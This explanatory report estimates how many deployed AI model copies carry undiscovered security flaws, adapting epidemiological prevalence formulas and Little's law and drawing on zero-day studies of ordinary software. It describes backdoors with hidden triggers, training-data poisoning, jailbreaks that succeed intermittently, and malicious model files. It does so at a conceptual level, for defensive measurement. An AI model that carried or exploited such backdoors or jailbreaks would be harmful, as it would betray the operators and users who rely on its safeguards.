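# Estimating how many deployed AI models carry undiscovered security flaws

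## Copies, versions, flaws and what counts as undiscovered

An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training and a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. Many copies of the same model may be running, some on company servers and some on the machines of people who downloaded the weights. These copies can contain security flaws. For example, an attacker may have tampered with the training data, or a user may have found a phrasing that gets around the model's safeguards. Developers can repair only the flaws they know about. This report estimates how many of the copies running today carry a flaw unknown to anyone able to fix it.

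There appears to be no accepted figure for how many deployed AI models carry undiscovered security flaws. Inspection alone cannot provide one, because undiscovered flaws are the ones it has missed so far. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people have an undiagnosed disease from the rate of new cases and how long each case lasts, and security researchers have applied the same idea to ordinary software. Any such estimate depends on what counts as one case, which is harder to decide for AI models than for patients.

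### What counts as one copy

A *model version* is one fixed set of weights. This is compatible with *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviews academic, regulatory and standards documents and defines a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, the calculations that apply those parameters to an input. The surrounding *system* includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the setting that controls how much chance affects word choice (the temperature) and any database the model consults. An operator can change all of these and still run the same version.

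The word "copy" is vaguer and can mean a weight file on a disk, a running process that has loaded the file and answers requests, or a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which entity in a language model could count as a mind, separates the hardware running a model from the model as it takes part in one conversation. One chip can serve many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation can run on servers in different cities, so the number of machines does not match the number of conversations.

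An invented example shows how much this matters. A company uses two versions of a model, and only the older one has a flaw. It keeps one file of the older version and runs it as 8 processes, each handling 25 conversations. Three offices each keep a file of the newer version, which runs as 12 processes in total, each handling 150 conversations.

| Unit | Flawed | Clean | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
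| Model versions | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Weight files | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Running processes | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Conversations | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, add another unit to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the household is dealing with one agent or eighteen. They are concerned with legal liability, but the question also matters for counting security flaws. All eighteen share any flaws in their common weights, though each may receive different inputs.

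The most useful unit for security is the *deployed copy*: one installation or running process of a model that users or programs can reach. Attackers cannot interact with a file that nobody loads, and the number of conversations mostly measures traffic. Operators also update or shut down models by deployed copy. How much each copy matters separately depends on who holds the weights. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, so one change reaches every user and all the copies of a version can improve together. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot change or recall existing copies. Hosting makes estimation harder for outsiders because users generally cannot see which version is answering them, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*.

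### Four kinds of flaw

Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, including social bias as well as security problems. A count of security flaws needs a narrower definition that covers backdoors, poisoning flaws, jailbreaks and malicious model files.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a small white square in an image. An effective trigger is rare in normal inputs, so ordinary use seldom reveals the backdoor.

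*Poisoning* is tampering with training to change what a model learns, most often through the training data. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, while other poisoning uses no trigger and instead lowers the model's general performance or changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. Because the two categories overlap, adding separate totals for backdoors and poisoning will count some flaws twice.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack, which is something a user does. To count flawed copies, one has to restate it as a property of a model version, such as giving way to a particular input. This complicates the count because people can write unlimited inputs, whereas a backdoor usually has one trigger or a small family of them.

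A *malicious model file* runs harmful code when somebody loads it, whatever its weights do. The taxonomy's glossary has no entry for it, probably because the taxonomy covers attacks on the statistical nature of machine learning, while a malicious file exploits ordinary software. Retraining the model would not help, but deleting the file or loading it in a way that cannot execute code would.

A deployed copy can have several flaws, and thousands of copies can share the same flaw. The *stock* at a given moment may therefore mean the number of flaws or the number of flawed copies, and anyone estimating it has to state which they are counting.

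### The life of a flaw

A flaw enters a version when someone trains the weights or builds the file. Somebody may later find it and may report it to the developer, who may prepare a fix. Operators then install the fix or retire the version. *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, tracks whether the vendor knows about a flaw, whether a fix is ready and whether users have it. It records separately whether the public knows and whether attacks have begun, since these events can happen in almost any order. For example, criminals can exploit a flaw for months before the developer hears of it.

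An *undiscovered flaw* is one unknown to the party able to fix it, even if an attacker knows it. A *secret flaw* is one that at least one person knows but that is not yet public or fixed. The developer may already know about a secret flaw. The second definition follows *Empirical Estimates and Observations of 0Day Vulnerabilities* (McQueen, McQueen and colleagues, 2009), which estimated the number of such flaws in ordinary software.

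Suppose a flaw enters a model on 1 January. A researcher finds it on 1 July and reports it on 1 August, the developer has a fix on 1 September, and an operator installs it on 1 December.

| Period | Known to nobody | Secret | Known to developer, unfixed | Undiscovered | Present in this copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| July | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
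| August | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| September to November | no | no | no | no | yes |

The flaw was undiscovered for seven months, secret for two, known to the developer but unfixed for one, and present for eleven. If the developer had fixed it in a day instead of a month, the flaw would have been present for ten months but still undiscovered for seven. Repair time affects only the later stocks. Multiplying the rate of new flaws by the time developers take to fix them estimates the number of reported flaws awaiting repair, which may be far from the number that nobody responsible has heard of.

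The secret stock and the undiscovered stock overlap only in July. An estimate of secret flaws leaves out those that nobody has found and includes some that the developer is already working on, so it can be higher or lower than the number of undiscovered flaws.

Many flaws never pass through all these stages. McQueen and colleagues note that a programmer may remove a flaw by accident before anyone finds it, or that it may stay hidden until the software goes out of use. A vendor may also learn of a flaw, say nothing and leave it unfixed until the software is obsolete. Retraining presumably also removes some flaws from AI models by accident, though nobody would have a record of it.

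The developer of a downloaded model can release corrected weights, but only the operator can install them, so the report has to define who is "able to fix it". The simplest rule is that a flaw counts as discovered when the developer learns of it, and any delay by the operator counts as installation time.

### Prevalence, incidence and duration

In medicine, the *prevalence* of a condition is the share of a population that has it at a given time, its *incidence* is the number of new cases in a period, and its *duration* is how long a case lasts. In a town of 10,000 people where 100 catch a cold every week and each cold lasts a week, about 100 people, or 1%, have a cold on any day. Only one person a week develops diabetes there, but people live with it for twenty years on average. If those rates have held for decades, about 1,000 people, or 10% of the town, have diabetes today. Diabetes has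 a hundredth of the incidence of colds but ten times the prevalence, because it lasts so much longer.

For AI models, the population is the set of deployed copies, and incidence is the *introduction rate*, the number of new flaws or flawed copies that appear in a given time. Duration is the time a flaw spends in the state being counted, and a simple formula links the three when the rates hold steady. The closest parallel to copies with undiscovered flaws is people with undiagnosed diabetes. They leave that group when a doctor diagnoses them, so earlier screening shrinks the group but a better drug doesn't. The number of diagnoses a clinic makes in a year also differs from the number of people who fell ill that year, just as the *discovery rate* of flaws differs from the introduction rate.

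### Where the definitions come under strain

Some jailbreaks work only occasionally. If one succeeds in 3% of independent attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of seeing no success and passing the model as clean, while an attacker who tries it 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Cattell and colleagues point out that machine-learning models lack the clear line between exploited and unexploited states that ordinary software has, and that a reported problem must pass some test of statistical validity. They give the example of a spam filter, whose maker learns almost nothing from one missed message, while an easy way to evade the filter is worth reporting. Whether a copy counts as flawed therefore depends on a threshold, which the estimator has to publish along with the number of attempts. The threshold should probably vary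 with the harm, since some outputs are unacceptable even once. The temperature setting can also shift the success rate, so two copies of the same version may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

A filter outside the model can block a flaw that remains in the weights. Sun and colleagues treat input and output filters as part of the system rather than the model, though they consider filters with trained parameters a borderline case. On that view, the version is still flawed even if an effective filter keeps users of a deployed copy from reaching the flaw, and anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without the filter can still reach it. McQueen and colleagues describe a similar case in ordinary software, where a change that shortens users' input happens to make an undiscovered memory error unreachable, and they count the error as accidentally patched. For AI models, it seems safer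 to count flawed versions separately from copies in which the flaw is reachable, because operators change filters more easily than they change weights.

Reworded attacks are harder to count. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on AI may show up query by query, with dozens or even hundreds of methods for computing a harmful change to an input. If every new wording of a known jailbreak is a new flaw, the stock has no natural limit and the discovery rate mostly reflects how long testers keep trying. If all wordings of one method are a single flaw, a new wording adds nothing to the undiscovered stock, because the flaw is already known. It remains unfixed, even if the developer has blocked the original wording and believes the problem is solved. Grouping by method gives a steadier count but requires a judgement about where one method ends and the next begins.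 Bieringer and colleagues add that some weaknesses may have no fix, in which case a flaw can stay in the known but unfixed stock for as long as the version runs.

A fine-tuned descendant is an existing model that someone has trained further, and it counts as a new version because its weights are new. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion for adapters, which are small trained additions to an unchanged base model, but they leave open how large a change must be before the law should treat the result as a new model. According to Bieringer and colleagues, reusing a model may pass on its weaknesses. Further training may also weaken or erase a flaw, so each descendant needs its own test. If a hundred descendants keep a backdoor from one ancestor, they should be counted as a hundred flawed versions but only one attack.

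Their makers may also differ in what they know. CERT/CC tracks each combination of vendor and product separately. If a vulnerability affects three vendors, one may have heard of it while the other two have not. The same backdoor can be known in the original model and undiscovered in models derived from it. After learning of a flaw, each maker still has to build the repair into its own weights. CERT/CC warns in its guidance on software supply chains that every extra step between the party who fixes the code and the owner of the system lowers the chance of a timely fix.

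## The steady-state formula and its derivation

In the example town, 52 new cases of diabetes a year, each lasting twenty years, add up to 52 × 20 = 1,040 people with the disease. The same calculation works for flaws in AI models as long as the stock is in a *steady state*, meaning that as many flaws enter as leave. The calculation has several versions, which give nearly the same result unless flaws are common.

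### Balancing the flows

Suppose there is a fixed population of 1,000 deployed copies. Each copy is an installation whose operator occasionally loads a new model version, and some versions introduce a flaw. For now, we assume that a copy has at most one flaw at a time. P is the share of copies that are flawed, so 1,000 × P copies are flawed and 1,000 × (1 − P) are clean. The introduction rate I is the number of new flaws per clean copy per month, and D is the mean time in months that a copy stays flawed.

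Each month, 1,000 × (1 − P) × I clean copies become flawed. Other copies become clean again as operators replace the flawed version. If a copy stays flawed for D months on average, about one in D of the flawed copies becomes clean each month, which makes 1,000 × P / D copies. In a steady state the two flows are equal, and the 1,000 cancels:

(1 − P) × I = P / D

Rearranging gives

P / (1 − P) = I × D

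The left side is the *prevalence odds*, the number of flawed copies for every clean one. Solving for P gives what can be called the odds formula:

P = (I × D) / (1 + I × D)

Suppose 2% of clean copies become flawed each month and stay flawed for five months. Then I × D is 0.1 and P is 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1%. The flows balance at that level. If 91 of 1,000 copies are flawed and 909 are clean, about 18 clean copies (2% of 909) become flawed each month, and about 18 flawed copies (a fifth of 91) become clean.

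Reichenheim and Coutinho (2010), in *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies*, give the same equation for diseases and rearrange it to I = P / ((1 − P) × D), which gives the rate of new cases from how common a disease is and how long cases last. They work through hypothetical surveys in which a condition is twice as common in one group as in another. If the shares are 50% and 25% and cases last equally long in both groups, new cases appear three times as fast in the first group. If cases last ten times as long in the first group, new cases appear there at only 0.3 times the rate in the second. A survey that found backdoors in twice as many downloaded copies as hosted ones would therefore be weak evidence about which kind of copy acquires them more often, unless somebody also knew how long they last in each.

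### The size of the rarity error

Most people who use the relation drop the denominator and write P ≈ I × D. The European Medicines Agency's *Points to consider on the estimation and reporting on the prevalence* (2019), guidance for companies seeking rare-disease status for a drug, gives this as the usual form when incidence and duration are stable. The approximation applies the rate to the whole population, although only clean copies can become flawed, so it overestimates P by a factor of exactly 1 + I × D.

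| I × D | Shortcut | Odds formula | Shortcut too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 300% | 75% | 4 |

When I × D = 0.1, the shortcut's error is 10%, which is probably smaller than the uncertainty in any introduction rate we could currently estimate for AI models. When I × D = 1, the shortcut gives a flawed share of 100%, but the correct share is 50%.

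The error comes entirely from the denominator of the rate. In the town with diabetes, 52 new cases a year among all 10,000 residents is a rate of 0.0052, and multiplying by twenty years gives the right prevalence of 10.4%. Dividing the same 52 cases by the 8,960 residents without diabetes gives a rate of 0.0058, and the shortcut then gives 11.6%, which the odds formula corrects to 10.4%. So a published rate of "new flaws per 1,000 copies a year" is usable only if its publisher states whether the 1,000 include copies that were already flawed.

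### Little's law

Counting flaws instead of shares removes the problem of the denominator. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a theorem for this that people now call Little's law:

stock = arrival rate × mean time in the state

Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved the steady-state formula for a very wide class of waiting lines. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gave a much shorter proof, which a small invented example can illustrate. During one year, three flaws enter a model and leave it after two, three and seven months. The area under a plot of the number of flaws present against time is 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 flaw-months. Dividing that area by twelve months gives the average stock, one flaw. Dividing it by the three flaws gives the mean duration, four months. The arrival rate is three flaws in twelve months, or 0.25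 a month, and multiplying it by the mean duration gives the average stock, 0.25 × 4 = 1.

In general, if the area is A, the period is T and the number of arrivals is N, then A/T = (N/T) × (A/N). Little explains that this works because a customer in a queue adds to its length while accumulating waiting time. Likewise, a flaw present throughout March adds one to the stock in March and one month to its own duration.

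The proof of Little's law does not assume that flaws are rare. The law holds when 900 of 1,000 copies are flawed, and also when 5,000 flaws are spread over those copies. Rarity matters in the odds formula only because the number of arrivals depends on how many clean copies remain. The odds formula is a special case of the law in which the number of arrivals is I times the number of clean copies. Multiplying by D gives the number of flawed copies, and dividing by the number of clean copies then gives the odds. Little's law also justifies the step in which one in D of the flawed copies becomes clean each month. In a steady state, this is true for any spread of durations, not only when every flawed copy has the same chance of repair.

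The 1961 theorem concerns long-run averages and holds when the means are finite and the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Little also required the gaps between arrivals to have the same long-run average in every possible history of the process. In 2011 he showed that over a finite period the law is exact even when rates change. One of his examples is a supermarket that opens and closes empty, with customers arriving much faster at noon than at seven.

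When the period does not begin and end empty, Little counts items already present at the start as arrivals and counts only the time they spend inside the period. Suppose two flaws are present on 1 January. One disappears after three months and the other outlasts the year, while a third enters on 1 July and also outlasts the year. Together they spend 3 + 12 + 6 = 21 flaw-months in the year, so the average stock is 1.75. Counting all three as arrivals gives a rate of 0.25 a month, and multiplying this by the mean time inside the year, seven months, also gives 1.75. Any complete record satisfies the law exactly, so this agreement is not evidence that the stock is steady. The seven-month mean also understates how long these flaws last, since two of them remain at the end of the year. Little says the finite version is for measurement, not forecasting. Estimating today's stock from last year's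 arrival rate and a typical duration still requires a steady state.

### Choosing the state to count

Little's law leaves open what the "system" is, provided that the number in it, the time spent in it and the arrivals to it all refer to the same thing. The same law can therefore give every stock in a flaw's life. The flaw described earlier was undiscovered for seven months, secret for two, known to the developer but unfixed for one, and present for eleven. If ten flaws with that history enter every month, the steady stocks are 70 undiscovered flaws, 20 secret flaws, 10 flaws known to the developer but unfixed, and 110 flaws present in all.

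Flaws caught before release are like customers who never join a queue. Little gives two ways to make the law hold in that case. Either the arrival rate includes only the customers who join, or it includes everyone and those who don't join count as having waited for zero time. Suppose that training runs introduce 40 flaws a year, that testing before release catches 30 of them, and that the other ten last half a year in deployment. The stock of deployed flaws is then 10 × 0.5 = 5. Counting all 40 gives the same result, because their average time in deployment is an eighth of a year and 40 × 0.125 = 5. Multiplying 40 by 0.5 mixes the two conventions and wrongly gives 20.

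The law also holds separately for each class of item, which suits flaws of very different kinds. The figures here are again invented:

| Kind of flaw | New per month | Mean duration (months) | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Malicious model files | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Both | 52 | 1.25 | 65 |

The overall duration of 1.25 months is an average over all 52 arrivals. Using the plain average of 20 and 0.5 months, which is 10.25 months, would give a stock of 533, about eight times the correct number.

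Files removed within days add little to the stock at any given time, however many people load them. Prevalence has the same limitation for brief illnesses, so the European Medicines Agency asks for the yearly number of new cases instead when a condition lasts less than a year. An estimate of how many operators a malicious file will harm this year should probably also count new cases over the year.

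### Which average duration

In Little's law, the stock depends on durations only through their mean. Suppose 100 flaws enter each month. If every flaw lasts three months, the stock is 300. If 90 of each month's flaws last one month and the other ten last 21 months, the mean is still three months and the stock is still 300, made up of 90 brief flaws and 210 long-lived ones.

However, a survey would find different things in the two cases. In the mixed case, long-lived flaws are 10% of the arrivals but 70% of the stock. The average total duration of the flaws present on a given day is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 21 = 15 months, five times the average for flaws that enter. Freeman and Hutchison examined this difference for diseases in the American Journal of Epidemiology in 1980, and gave exact methods for converting between the durations of cases found in a survey and the durations of new cases in the same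 steady population. For Little's law, D has to be the mean over flaws as they enter. An analyst who followed each backdoor known to exist today to its end and averaged their durations would multiply the arrival rate by too large a number.

An error in D causes a proportional error in the stock. In *Type 1 diabetes in 2017*, Green, Hede and colleagues (2021) estimated how many people worldwide have the disease by multiplying new cases by mean duration, country by country and by age at onset. Under good care, they put the mean duration at 60.4 years for people who develop the disease before age 15 and 8.5 years for those who develop it at 65 or later. They shortened these figures for countries with high child mortality, where many patients lack insulin. From 234,710 new cases a year, they estimated that about 9.0 million people were living with the disease, which implies an average duration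 of roughly 38 years. When they used shorter durations with the same number of new cases, the total fell by 28%. Their general margin for the estimate is 15% either way. They also assumed that new cases each year equal deaths among patients, which can be only roughly true because, as they report, incidence has been changing over time in different countries.

### Flaws present at release

The odds formula assumes that a flaw can reach any clean copy in any month. This is true of an installation, whose operator may load a poisoned version at any time, but not of a model version. A version's weights never change, so any backdoor in them was there at release, and the monthly rate of new backdoors per clean version would always be zero.

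Inherited diseases raise the same problem. In *A systematic review of the prevalence of Morquio A syndrome*, Leadley, Lang and colleagues (2014) studied a rare enzyme deficiency that shortens life. They note that incidence is less useful for a condition that people can neither acquire nor be cured of. They multiplied the share of babies born with the disease by patients' life expectancy, 25.3 years, and divided by the life expectancy of the whole population. In Japan, 1 in 500,000 babies was born with it. If general life expectancy is 80 years, a round number chosen for illustration, about 1 in 1.6 million living people would have the disease. Orphanet's *Prevalence and incidence of rare diseases* (2019), which lists thousands of conditions, uses the same formula for diseases present at birth and multiplies incidence by mean duration where it has only incidence data.

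For model versions, let q be the share that ship with a flaw unknown to the developer, and L the mean time a version stays in use. D is the mean time from release until the developer learns of the flaw or the version goes out of use, whichever happens first. If developers release R versions a day, Little's law gives R × L versions in use. Flawed versions arrive at the rate q × R and stay undiscovered for D, so there are q × R × D of them. Dividing one stock by the other, R cancels:

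P = q × D / L

Suppose q = 2%, D = 60 days and L = 180 days. If developers release one version a day, 180 are in use. A flawed version appears every 50 days and stays undiscovered for 60, so on average 1.2 versions in use have an undiscovered flaw, and 1.2 / 180 = 0.67%. This is a third of the share at release, because each flaw is undiscovered for only a third of a version's working life. The formula has both D and L because a version can leave the undiscovered group while it is still in use, whereas a Morquio patient leaves the count by dying.

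D counts only time before retirement. Suppose every version runs for exactly 180 days, and researchers would need 200 days on average to find a flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. Many flawed versions are retired before anyone finds the flaw, and the mean undiscovered time in use is about 119 days. With q still at 2%, P is 1.3%. Using 200 days for D would give 2.2%, which is impossible here, since only 2% of versions were ever flawed and all versions run equally long.

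The same expression follows from a broader argument about lifetimes. The University of Helsinki's *Health-illness model revisited*, a set of lecture slides based on a 1991 paper by the statistician Niels Keiding, shows that the mean time a person spends ill equals the risk of ever falling ill times the mean duration of illness. Dividing that time by the mean length of life gives the share of the population that is ill at any moment. The illness can begin at any age, so for an installation, q can be the chance of ever becoming flawed during its working life, provided it becomes flawed at most once.

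### Several flaws in one copy

So far each copy has had at most one flaw, but a real copy may have several. Suppose new flaws reach a copy independently of one another at a constant rate, and that the duration of one does not depend on the others. The number present at a given moment then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. By Little's law its mean is m = arrival rate × mean duration, and again the spread of durations makes no difference. The chance that a Poisson count is zero is exp(−m), where exp is the exponential function, so the share of copies with at least one flaw is

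P = 1 − exp(−m)

| m, or I × D | At most one flaw at a time | Several flaws possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |

At m = 0.05, hardly any copy has two flaws, so the choice of formula makes little difference. At m = 3, the odds formula predicts that a quarter of copies have no flaws, while the Poisson formula predicts only a twentieth.

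The two formulas differ in how they treat a copy that is already flawed. With one new flaw every two months on average and a duration of six months, m = 3. If a copy can have only one flaw at a time, it is clean for two months on average and then flawed for six, so it is flawed 75% of the time. If flaws can accumulate, others usually enter before the first is gone, and the copy becomes clean only when none remain. The mean clean spell is still two months, but the mean flawed spell is about 38 months, so the copy is flawed about 95% of the time. Using 38 months as D in the odds formula gives the same 95%. Both formulas are right if D is the time a copy stays flawed in the odds formula and the time a single flaw lasts in the Poisson formula.

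When flaws can accumulate, the shortcut's figure of 300% is correct as an average of three flaws per copy, though it is impossible as a share of copies. About 5% of copies then have no flaws, 15% have one, 22% have two, 22% have three and 35% have four or more.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI models, since one poisoned dataset could plant several flaws at once and some operators are more careless than others. Clustering leaves the average number of flaws per copy unchanged but lowers the share of copies that have any. If half the copies average six flaws and the other half never acquire one, the overall average is still three, but only about 50% of copies are flawed instead of 95%.

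Flaws present at release need a further adjustment because they do not arrive evenly over a version's life. For example, if versions ship with an average of three flaws, following a Poisson distribution, and stay in use for 180 days, and developers find every flaw at exactly 60 days, then 95% of versions in their first 60 days have undiscovered flaws and none of the older ones do. The share of all versions in use with undiscovered flaws is therefore about 32%. Using only the average number of undiscovered flaws per version, 3 × 60 / 180 = 1, would give 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

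### The assumptions

The formulas rest on different conditions, and an estimate can fail on one without failing on the others.

| Condition | Odds formula | Little's law | Release formula (qD/L) | Poisson formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates and durations have been steady for longer than flaws last | yes | yes, unless every entry and exit is on record | yes | yes |
| The rate and the duration refer to the same state | yes | yes | yes | yes |
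| D is an average over all flaws that enter, including those nobody finds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A copy or version has at most one flaw, or D runs until the last one goes | yes | no | yes | no |
| The rate is an average over the clean copies | yes | no | no | no |
| Flaws enter independently, at the same rate in every copy | no | no | no | yes |

When operators differ, I × D must be averaged over only the copies that are currently clean. Suppose half the copies belong to careful operators and never acquire a flaw, while I × D is 1 for the rest. Half of the second group is flawed, so the overall share P is 25%. Two thirds of the clean copies belong to careful operators, so the average I × D is one third, and the odds formula gives the correct 25%. Weighting the two groups equally would instead give an I × D of 0.5 and a P of 33%. The Helsinki slides state a related condition, that the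 rate of falling ill must not depend on age. If it does, the odds formula holds only with a rate averaged over people who are currently healthy.

The odds formula also assumes a population of constant size in which clean copies replace those that go out of use. When rates or population size change, as they do for AI models, the steady-state formulas no longer apply directly, and the analyst has to follow the flows over time. Epidemiology has more general equations for this case. Keiding (1991), in *Age-Specific Incidence and Prevalence*, modelled each person as healthy, ill or dead, with incidence as the rate of moving from healthy to ill and prevalence as the probability of being ill. Brinks and Landwehr (2015), in *A new relation between prevalence and incidence of a chronic disease*, expressed the relation between incidence and prevalence as a differential equation in age and calendar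 time. With it, an analyst can calculate the rate of new cases from two surveys and the death rates of healthy and ill people.

In simulated surveys of dementia in German men, taken five years apart, the method recovered the true incidence to within 2% at every age when patients' death rate did not depend on how long they had been ill. When it did depend on that but the calculation used a single average, the error grew to almost 10% at the oldest age. The equivalent for AI would be two surveys of the same kinds of model, some months apart, together with records of how quickly flawed and clean versions go out of use. This would avoid having to count new flaws as they enter, which nobody can do directly. The number of flaws discovered is not a safe substitute for that count.

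## Two estimates of secret software flaws made this way

For ordinary software, researchers have twice estimated how many secret flaws exist on an average day. Both estimates rely on two company programmes that buy flaws from the people who find them. iDefense started its programme in 2002, and TippingPoint started the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) in 2005. Each programme tells the software's maker about a flaw it has bought and publishes the details later, usually once a fix is ready. It also publishes a dated timeline, which is a rare public record of how long a flaw stayed secret.

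### From 491 flaws to 2,500

McQueen and colleagues collected the timelines of 491 flaws that the two programmes published between January 2006 and May 2008. Reliable discovery dates were rare, so they measured each flaw's life from the day the vendor heard of it to the day the public did. The mean was 131.8 days, with a standard deviation of 136.8 days, which suggests many short lives and a few very long ones. They fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Under their fit, half of all flaws last less than 86 days, but a few long-lived ones raise the mean to 138 days.

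The two programmes handled only about 3% of the flaws that became public in those years. To cover the rest, the authors used the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of announced flaws. For each entry, a computer drew a random lifespan from the fitted distribution and counted the flaw as secret for that many days before its publication date. For example, a flaw published on 1 June with a drawn lifespan of 60 days would count as secret from 2 April to 31 May. The authors totalled the secret flaws for each past day and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. They estimated that in 2006, the worst year, there were about 2,500 secret flaws on any given day.

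This simulation is Little's law worked backward from announcements. A flaw that will be announced s days from now is in today's stock if its lifespan is at least s days. If a constant A flaws are announced per day, today's stock is A times the sum, over every s, of the share of flaws that last at least s days. That sum equals the mean lifespan, so the stock is A times the mean lifespan. Because A is the rate at which flaws leave the stock, this matches Little's law only in a steady state.

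McQueen and colleagues also tried the multiplication, using 169 days, the mean for ZDI's later flaws, and got a result close to the simulation's. Readers can repeat the full calculation using the database's count for 2006, which CERIAS's *2007*, a blog post from Purdue University's information security centre, gives as 6,605 flaws, or 18.1 a day.

| Lifespans used | Mean in days | 18.1 × mean | Simulation |
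|---|---|---|---|
| 491 flaws, as measured | 131.8 | 2,385 | |
| 491 flaws, log-normal fit | 138 | 2,490 | about 2,500 |
| 15 flaws timed from discovery | 256 | 4,630 | about 4,500 |

The simulation drew its lifespans from the fitted curve, which probably explains why the 138-day mean is closer to the published figure than the measured mean is.

The last row uses 15 flaws from a research group that the authors agreed not to name. The group knew when it discovered each flaw, so these lifespans include the time before the vendor heard about it. The median lifespan was 200 days. A different group had independently found and published the same 15 flaws, which gave the authors some assurance about the dates. They warned that there was no evidence that the 15 flaws were representative and that nobody should have high confidence in the estimate of 4,500. They still thought this estimate might be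 the more realistic one, because a flaw becomes secret when someone discovers it.

McQueen and colleagues call the estimate of 2,500 conservative because it leaves out the time between a flaw's discovery and the report to the vendor. However, the simulation gives flaws a lifespan typical of purchased ones, which may push the estimate up. Some finders publish a flaw without warning the vendor, and its lifespan by this measure is zero days. The buyers also preferred serious flaws in widely used products, which may take longer to fix than the average flaw in the database.

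### Lifespans that differ by period and severity

The authors gathered their data in two batches, split at August 2007, and compared the mean logarithms of the lifespans to test whether lifespans had changed. If nothing had changed, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would arise by chance with probability 0.016 for ZDI and 0.0085 for iDefense. They concluded that lifespans, or the way the programmes chose flaws, had probably changed, and that anyone making such estimates may need to keep collecting new data.

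Little's law uses the plain mean, however, and the evidence that this mean changed is weaker. ZDI's mean rose from 113 to 170 days, an increase of nearly three times the standard error of the difference. iDefense's rose from 125 to 139 days, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. At 18.1 announcements a day, ZDI's earlier mean gives a stock of about 2,040 flaws and its later mean gives about 3,070.

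Flaws scoring 8 or more out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale lasted 144 days on average, compared with 111 days for the rest. This surprised the researchers, who had expected vendors to fix the worst flaws fastest. Under the scale's official bands, the means were 91 days for low, 110 for medium and 133 for high severity, though only eight flaws were in the low band. The pattern might come from the choice of data, or serious flaws may be harder to repair. If the pattern is real, flaws scoring 8 or more would make up about 51% of the stock on any given day, compared with 44% of the flaws the researchers scored.

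### Dates near the present

Working backwards from announcements undercounts secret flaws on recent dates, because flaws that are secret today will only be announced later. On the last day of the data, the simulated stock is zero. With the fitted lifespans and a steady flow of announcements, the method would find about half of the flaws that were secret 90 days before the data ends, and about 88% of those that were secret one year before. The estimate for 2006 was fairly safe from this undercount because data collection was still under way in 2008.

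An analyst can estimate today's stock of secret flaws by multiplying the current announcement rate by a mean lifespan, but this works only if the rate is steady. *Software vulnerabilities published per month* (Poleg, 2026) shows monthly publications roughly tripling between early 2024 and mid-2026. If that growth continued and lifespans were like those of the 491 flaws, today's stock would be at least a sixth larger than this estimate, because the flaws now secret will come out at a faster rate. Poleg adds that the count measures reporting activity, so a rise need not mean that software has become less secure.

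The dates are also unreliable. McQueen and colleagues found that the database gave 1,113 flaws a publication date of 31 December 2004, nearly half of the total that CERIAS lists for that year, so their simulated stock dropped sharply on that day. The database still does not track when a flaw became public, as jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) notes, so its 48,175 entries for 2025 do not show how many flaws people disclosed that year.

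### Frei's count of two companies' holdings

In *The Known Unknowns*, a brief that the security-testing company NSS Labs published in December 2013, Frei counted how many unpublished flaws the same two programmes held each day. He had the purchase and publication dates, so he didn't need a formula. On 1 August 2012, for example, iDefense held 20 unpublished flaws and ZDI held 93. His averages for 2010 to 2012 can be compared with the publication rate multiplied by the mean time from purchase to publication.

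| Vendors | Flaws published | Mean days held | Rate × mean | Frei's daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,026 | 187 | 175 | 152 |
| Microsoft, Apple, Oracle, Sun and Adobe | 452 | 151 | 62 | 58 |

The multiplication gives a figure 15% too high for all vendors and 7% too high for the five large ones. It counts the whole life of every flaw published in the three years, including any time before 2010, but leaves out flaws that the programmes bought during those years and still held at the end of 2012. In a steady state these errors cancel. Here, the difference between 175 and 152 over 1,096 days comes to about 25,000 flaw-days, so the queue at the start of 2010 must have had that much more accumulated waiting time than the queue at the end of 2012.

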